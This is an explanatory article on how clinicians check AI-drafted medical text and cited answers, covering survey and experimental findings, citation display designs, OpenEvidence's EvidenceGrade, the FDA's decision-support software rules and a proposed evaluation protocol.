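In a survey at a large Romanian hospital, the 56 health professionals who used AI at least weekly for clinical documents estimated that they checked 70.3% of its output line by line before putting it in the record (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*). Most of them used ChatGPT, mainly for referral letters and discharge documents. The survey ran from January to March 2026 and had 126 respondents.

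Most users seem to check much of the output and accept some without checking it. The 70% average has a published uncertainty range of 65.6% to 75.0%, which for 56 people implies a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. If most people checked everything and the rest checked nothing, the standard deviation would be about 46 points.

Of the 56 users, 36 had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. This figure counts anyone who had ever found such an error, and people who check more are more likely to find one, so it is not an error rate. Users with greater trust in AI's accuracy reported checking a smaller share of its output (a correlation of −0.31). Trust may lead people to check less, or people who check less may trust AI more because they see fewer of its errors.

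The survey concerns drafts, most of them from a general chatbot, so its figures do not transfer directly to answers with citations. A writer can check a draft letter against what they know about the patient, but has to open a source to check a cited answer. The respondents worked at a single hospital, and fewer than half of those invited replied. People may overstate how carefully they check, especially when the survey comes from their own institution.

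Checking also does not always catch errors. Medical Economics describes a test in which 20 primary care physicians handled AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and only one physician caught all four. Between seven and nine sent each faulty draft unedited, so for each error, at least four physicians edited the draft but left the error in. A survey could accurately count those physicians as having reviewed the text. Afterwards, 90% of the participants said they trusted the AI's performance.

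In interviews, physicians often describe themselves as careful and worry about their colleagues. For *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* (2026), Ketchersid, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 physicians at a California health system that had introduced software to write notes from recorded visits. Many described a "trust but verify" approach. Some trusted other physicians' notes less because they suspected their colleagues had not properly reviewed the AI's text. Interviews are a good way to uncover such suspicions, but they cannot show whether the suspicions are fair.

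### Whether clinicians open the citations

Clicks on citations would measure checking more directly than people's memories of it. A company that runs a web-based tool could record them, but Jeannot's summary of the *JAMA* study, which covers users, topics and retention, gives no figure for clicks. The closest measurement is still Ding and colleagues' experiment, in which members of the public seldom checked citations.

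Click counts would still be hard to interpret. A doctor may open a paper, see a familiar journal name and close it. Another may open nothing because the answer confirms what they already know or the passage is visible without a click. A low overall rate would therefore be less worrying than a low rate for treatment questions outside the doctor's field, where they have little else to go on. To learn whether opening sources prevents errors, researchers would also need to know which answers were wrong and what the doctor did next.

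Some newer features make the source harder to see. PYMNTS's *OpenEvidence Brings Hands-Free Medical AI to 860,000 Clinicians* describes a voice mode that lets clinicians ask a question and hear the answer without touching a screen. A doctor whose hands are busy may find this useful, but would have to stop and look at the screen to check a dose against its source.

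## Design choices for the display and the evidence for each

Several choices about what to show beside each claim could correct the misreadings described so far. In the table, "tested" means that researchers compared the design, or something close to it, with an alternative and measured how people responded.

| Design choice | Misreading it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "This passage supports the claim" instead of "verified" | The tool has confirmed that the claim is correct | Proposal |
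| Marks on the unsupported words | A partly supported claim is entirely right or entirely wrong | Similar marks tested, with mixed results |
| Date, population and drug beside the excerpt | The passage is current and fits this patient | Proposal |
| Contrary evidence beside the claim | Experts agree | Similar designs tested on non-clinicians, with little effect on behaviour |
| A visible "evidence not found" | A claim without a citation is as well supported as the rest | Proposal |
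| Excerpt inside the tool's own window | A citation is proof, so there is no need to read the source | Studied with laypeople, without a direct comparison |
| A check before the clinician changes an answer | The AI's answer must be better than one's own | Order of steps tested with physicians, but the check itself is a proposal |

### One claim in two displays

Suppose the doctor of the 62-year-old man receives the outdated claim about aspirin, and the tool has checked it against the Task Force's 2016 recommendation. A display with a bare badge could look like this:

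> The Task Force leaves the decision to start aspirin at 62 to the patient.
>
> ✓ Supported

A display that states the scope of the check could look like this, although a real one would quote the guideline instead of paraphrasing it:

> The Task Force leaves the decision to start aspirin at 62 to the patient.
>
> This passage supports the claim: Starting low-dose aspirin is an individual decision for adults aged 60 to 69 with a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 10% or more.
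>
> Source: US Preventive Services Task Force, 2016. About: starting aspirin in people without cardiovascular disease.
>
> Not checked: newer recommendations, other organizations' advice, this patient's record.

In both displays, the claim is wrong even though its "supported" status is accurate. The badge alone doesn't show what supports the claim, so the doctor may think the tool has confirmed the advice. "This passage supports the claim" refers only to the text that follows, where the doctor can also see that the advice depends on the patient's risk.

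The year shows that the advice is a decade old. The population description helps the doctor notice if the tool has used advice for people who already have heart disease. The last line matters most here because the error is in something the tool didn't check.

The longer display gives the doctor a reason to look further, but it does not correct the claim, and a hurried doctor may not look. A better tool would check for a newer version of the recommendation itself and either show "Replaced in 2022" or drop the claim. That would require an up-to-date list of which recommendations have replaced which.

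The longer display also adds about 50 words per claim, so an answer with seven claims would grow by more than 350. Readers will probably stop noticing a "not checked" line that never changes. One compromise is to show the line once per answer and repeat it beside a claim only when something specific is missing, such as the patient's kidney function for a drug dose.

### Wording the status

People can read more into a label than its designers intended. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects, with labels such as "high confidence". One participant took that label to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

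Numbers were no clearer to participants. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was correct, and others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. Some switched between these meanings during the interview. Clinicians could misread a similarity score in the same ways.

The team then showed 5,151 American adults an example of a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with various confidence and source indicators or none. The indicators slightly affected first impressions, but this effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

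Clinicians seldom find out so quickly whether an answer was right, so a mistaken first impression may last longer in practice. Warren, Eser and colleagues did not compare "verified" with "supported by this passage", and nobody appears to have tested that change on clinicians. It adds only a few words, so it is a reasonable choice even without a trial. The label should also describe the check the software performs. Parambath and colleagues' software labels a sentence "verified" when its similarity score is high enough, and "closest match in the note" would be more accurate.

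### Marking the unsupported words

The label "partially supported" does not show which part of a claim lacks support. If the tool adds "at a dose of 81 mg a day" to the aspirin claim and the excerpt gives no dose, the display could underline just those words. The doctor would then need to check only the dose.

To do this, software has to divide the claim into parts. *TripleCheck* (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek, 2025) describes a system that turns an answer into statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. From one sentence about vitamin B12, it extracts one statement that a deficiency raises homocysteine levels and another that homocysteine is a risk factor for heart disease. It then checks each statement against the retrieved text and a knowledge graph.

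Such short statements can lose important conditions. In one of the paper's examples, a protein represses another "in response to" a third, but the extracted statements omit that condition. A medical claim could similarly lose "in adults aged 40 to 59". On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with known labels, the system had an F1 score of 0.70, where 1 is perfect. A display based on it would mark some supported words as unsupported and miss some unsupported ones.

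Marks can also make readers too suspicious. Warren, Eser and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced reliance on wrong answers but also led people to reject more correct ones. In another study they cite, answers were easier to check and readers trusted them more when highlighting showed how factual the text was.

A tool that warns clinicians when a quote doesn't support every detail of a claim could often raise false alarms. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, most details missing from a quote appeared elsewhere in the guideline text the model had read. A tool should therefore search that text again for a better quote before it marks a detail as unsupported. Clinicians would see fewer warnings, and a larger share of them would be correct.

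### Showing the source's date, population and drug

People look for signs of a source's quality even when a display hides its name. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 208 laypeople decided whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. Each verdict came with two evidence documents. The researchers left out the sources' names to avoid biasing participants and told them to treat the documents as reasonably reliable.

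Participants often complained that the source names were missing, and some tried to guess the source from the format and language of the evidence and, most often, from whether it contained statistics. Statistics are a poor guide to reliability, since an outdated guideline or a trial of the wrong drug can also contain them.

Naming the source avoids this guesswork but may introduce another bias, because a famous journal can make a weak match look convincing. The date, population and drug are more useful because the clinician can compare them with the question. A tool could also run an entity check, like the one Caruzzo and colleagues proposed, and display a warning such as "This trial tested simvastatin, not pravastatin."

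Labels that rate a source's relevance also need care. OpenEvidence applies its "Highly Relevant" tag when its search algorithm indicates that the source can be used directly to answer the question. The tag rates the source's relevance to the question, but a reader could easily think it means the source supports the sentence beside it.

Physicians who tried Verma and colleagues' summaries asked for more detail about sources, so there is some demand for this information. Its effect on decisions is untested. Showing it adds only one line per excerpt, but the software must extract the details correctly. Showing the wrong population could be worse than showing none, because it would hide the mismatch that the line is meant to reveal.

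### Showing contrary evidence and gaps

When sources conflict, a display can give each one its own status. For the claim that aspirin is an option at 62, one line could read "Task Force, 2022: contradicts" and another "American College of Cardiology, 2026: supports". The tool first has to search for conflicting sources. Wong and colleagues found that asking why a procedure was safe led to largely different sources than asking why it was dangerous, so a tool could search for both versions of a question.

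Pointing out a conflict may not change what people do. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues gave one group explanations of where the evidence agreed or disagreed with a claim and how this affected the system's certainty. This group followed wrong verdicts 32% of the time, compared with 36% without explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some participants found the explanations confusing. All groups could open the evidence, which may have let many participants find the conflicts themselves. PaperTrail's red cards for omitted claims also did not lead scientists to edit more.

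Clinicians need time to weigh contrary evidence, and showing a small, flawed study beside a large trial as if the two were equally strong can create a false balance. Showing contrary evidence seems most worthwhile when two guideline bodies disagree or when the conflicting source would change the treatment.

A display also needs to show when the tool found no support, because a reader may not notice a missing citation. "No support found in the five passages searched" would be a more accurate label than "Not supported", which can sound like "false".

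The difference matters because evidence often exists outside the documents a tool has checked. About 10% of the SciFact claims labeled as unsupported or contradicted had support in the knowledge graph that González and colleagues used. One of these claims, that vitamin B12 deficiency raises homocysteine, is well established but did not appear in the document supplied with it. Their system has a separate category for such claims and suggests fetching more evidence.

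A clear "not found" message could still lead clinicians to reject good advice. In the CORA experiment, physicians who saw no support for CORA's answer missed two-thirds of the corrections it offered. The message should therefore come with an easy next step, such as a wider search, although nobody appears to have tested this combination.

### Excerpt in view or behind a click

The experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues suggests that people read evidence far more often if they can open it without leaving the page. Participants could click a box to see each document beside the claim. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for all eight claims, and only three opened none. In earlier studies that used links to outside websites, people clicked the links in 10% to 28% of cases.

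The comparison between studies probably exaggerates the benefit of the layout. These participants were paid to assess claims, had up to five minutes for each one, and had to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. Clinicians with a patient waiting have less time and a different goal. The study also had no version with outside links, so it did not test the layout directly.

Participants could tell right verdicts from wrong ones to some extent. They followed the system's verdict 73% of the time when it was right, but still followed it 36% of the time when it was wrong, even with the evidence one click away.

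The experiment did test the effect of adding an AI explanation. The share of participants who opened all the evidence was 83% without an explanation and 55% to 57% with one, depending on the type. People seem to treat a fluent summary of the evidence as a substitute for reading it. A clinical tool that adds an AI-generated explanation of why a passage supports a claim could therefore discourage clinicians from reading the passage. However, the explanations in this study did not significantly change how often people followed wrong verdicts.

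The young chatbot users in the interviews preferred dropdowns to pop-up windows and liked exact quotes because they made checking easier. But the clinicians in Parambath and colleagues' study liked that nothing in the text interrupted their reading. A tool could keep excerpts permanently visible for drugs, doses and diagnoses, and show the others only when the reader clicks. This proposal depends on the software recognizing which claims matter most.

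### Asking for a check before an answer changes

Some designs slow clinicians down to counter the assumption that the AI must know better. One, known as cognitive forcing, has them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Another asks them whether the excerpt supports the AI's answer before they accept a change.

Every physician in the CORA experiment went through both steps, so it cannot show whether the steps helped. Xu and colleagues varied the order. Physicians who saw the AI's suggestion first appeared to defer to it more, although their final accuracy was no different.

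In everyday use, a search tool usually has no record of what the doctor originally planned. Having to type it in would take time and be irritating for a simple question about a dose. A check might be acceptable when a tool connected to the patient's record detects that the doctor is about to change a drug or diagnosis because of its answer, but this is also only a proposal.

A warning is less work for clinicians than a compulsory step. For example, the display could show a traffic light rating how accurate the AI's answer is likely to be. Researchers testing it would need to include both sound and flawed AI advice, because a warning could also discourage clinicians from following good advice.

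However, an accuracy warning and a support status can differ for the same claim. A good accuracy signal would be red for the outdated aspirin claim, but a correct support status based on the 2016 recommendation would be "fully supported". So even if the traffic light had an effect, support labels might not have the same one.

### Adding a grade for the quality of the evidence

OpenEvidence introduced EvidenceGrade, which rates the research behind an answer, in July 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*, the system first checks whether a question is suitable for grading, then scores the retrieved papers for quality, certainty and relevance. The final grade takes into account the studies' design, how consistent and precise their results are, and how directly they apply to the question.

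| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | The best achievable study designs for the question, such as randomized trials, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limitations, such as modest sample sizes |
| C | Weaker sources, such as expert opinion, or stronger designs with serious limitations |
| D | Case reports, preclinical data or reasoning from biological mechanisms |
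| U | The system cannot assign a grade |

A letter grade for the strength of the evidence adds information that a support status lacks. A claim that accurately describes a single case report could be fully supported and still get a D. An answer based on excellent trials could get an A even if one of its sentences misstated their results. Clinicians need both kinds of information, and neither shows whether the advice fits the patient.

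EvidenceGrade works differently from GRADE. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* requires a separate rating for each important outcome, covering both benefits and harms, and bases the ratings on systematic reviews. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains that the quality of evidence often varies between outcomes. Any overall rating is usually the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to the decision.

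EvidenceGrade grades an answer with a letter within moments, using the papers its search retrieved. If the search misses an important trial, the grade cannot reflect it. A single letter could also hide differences within the answer. For example, the Task Force's aspirin review found much stronger evidence on non-fatal heart attacks than on deaths from colorectal cancer, so an answer that mentioned both would need two grades.

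Fierce Healthcare explains how EvidenceGrade grades evidence but reports no test of whether the grades change clinicians' decisions. Samuel Finlayson, who helped lead the system's development, calls it "a starting point" that will improve with clinicians' help. The grades could make doctors more cautious about weak evidence, but they could also lead doctors to read an A as approval of every sentence in the answer. A trial could test for both effects by showing doctors the same answers with and without the grade, including some highly graded answers that misuse a citation.

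### The US rule on independent review

In the United States, showing the basis for a recommendation can affect whether software is legally a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in its current form on 29 January, sets out the four criteria that such software must meet:

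- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to health professionals, not patients.
- It is intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

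The FDA's guidance is final but not legally binding, and developers can meet the fourth criterion in ways other than those it recommends. Its recommendations include naming the intended users and patients, explaining in plain language how the software works and how well it performed in studies, and pointing out missing patient information. The FDA also recommends giving users access to the sources, such as guidelines with a date or version, and putting the details most relevant to the decision first to avoid information overload.

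Two of its examples show how much access to the evidence matters. A program that ranks cancer drugs meets the criterion because it provides full reports of the studies, briefly summarizes each study's strength, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and shows the drugs' warnings. Another program, which ranks treatments for depression, fails because users cannot get the full reports or see which studies best match the patient. A bare "supported" badge would clearly fall short of these recommendations, but the longer aspirin display would meet some of them.

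The rule depends on what the software is *intended* to make possible, so a tool could qualify for the exemption even if most of its users never opened a source. The FDA warns that people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, especially when time is short, and it does not apply the exemption to software for critical, time-sensitive decisions. But a doctor with ten minutes for a routine appointment may not have time to review the evidence either.

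Studies give only limited support to the idea that people will review the evidence for a claim just because they can. In the experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, most laypeople did so when their only task was to assess the claims. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants asked their own questions and seldom checked the citations.

How clinicians use an AI's supporting evidence may depend on their experience. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) had 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians use a system that predicts patients' risks and lets users explore the data behind each prediction. Senior clinicians explored the data significantly more than junior ones and used it to challenge the AI. Junior clinicians used the system mainly to structure their own analysis.

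The clinicians were more confident with the system, but their accuracy stayed about the same. With only 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest change. Even so, the results suggest that the least experienced clinicians may also review the least. That is a concern for tools such as OpenEvidence, which early-career physicians use most.

Clinicians may miss an error even when they review the evidence. The physicians in the CORA experiment had to judge every excerpt, yet wrong answers that seemed supported still misled many of them.

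There is still a good case for the rule. Clinicians have always used textbooks and journals without the FDA approving each page, and a requirement to clear every update could leave them with older information. Any review also requires access to the evidence, though access alone is not enough. The FDA could modestly improve the rule by asking developers to show that typical users can find and understand the basis for a recommendation, and notice when it doesn't fit. The guidance currently says that developers may need to do usability testing "in some cases".

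The FDA may eventually ask for more. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with comments due by 19 October. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asks whether tools for generalists carry different risks from tools for specialists. This matters because clinicians ask many questions outside their own field. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, according to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and the January guidance still stands.

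Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate the devices. This change would not directly affect software that the law excludes from the definition of a device. For that software, the clinician's own review remains the main safeguard.

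### How to evaluate a display

A good evaluation would measure how a display changes decisions when the advice is right and when it is wrong. The CORA paper, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, argues that testing the accuracy of answers and retrieval is not enough. The protocol proposed below extends the paper's suggested experiment to compare displays.

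Researchers would randomly assign clinicians to different displays of the same answers and evidence. For example, one group could see only the badge, another the longer display, and a third the excerpt without any status. Each clinician would first record a decision alone, then see the AI's advice and make a final decision. The cases should include subtle errors, such as outdated guidelines and trials of the wrong drug, and some questions from outside the clinician's field.

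The results should appear separately for four kinds of cases.

| | Excerpt supports the claim | Excerpt does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Do clinicians adopt useful advice? | Does a missing or poor excerpt lead them to reject good advice? |
| Advice is wrong | Does genuine but outdated or misapplied evidence mislead them? | Do they notice that the evidence is inadequate? |

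An expert panel should use the full sources to decide in advance which cell each case belongs to. Clinicians' views on whether the excerpt supports the claim are also worth recording, but as a measure of the display's effect rather than as a way to classify cases. Researchers should also record how long each decision takes and which sources the clinician opens. A busy clinic may not keep using a display that doubles the time per question, even if it prevents errors.

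A study of a new display needs more cases of wrong advice that appears supported than of any other kind, because earlier studies have had so few. If the display raised the share of clinicians who resist such advice from 35% to 55%, researchers would need about 93 relevant decisions per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, compared with the 23 in the CORA study. A decision is relevant only if the clinician was right before seeing the advice, so if 71% are right alone, researchers would need about 130 questions with such advice per display to get 93 relevant decisions. They would need more if each clinician answered several of these questions, since one person's decisions tend to be similar.

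An experiment like this would contain far more wrong advice than a good tool gives, so researchers should also calculate the effect for a realistic mix. For example, a display might make clinicians 20 percentage points more likely to resist wrong advice but 5 points less likely to adopt right advice. In the CORA study, the physician was right and CORA was wrong in 48 decisions, while CORA was right and the physician was wrong in 171. With that mix, the display would save about ten right answers and lose about nine corrections. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much each kind of error would harm the patient.
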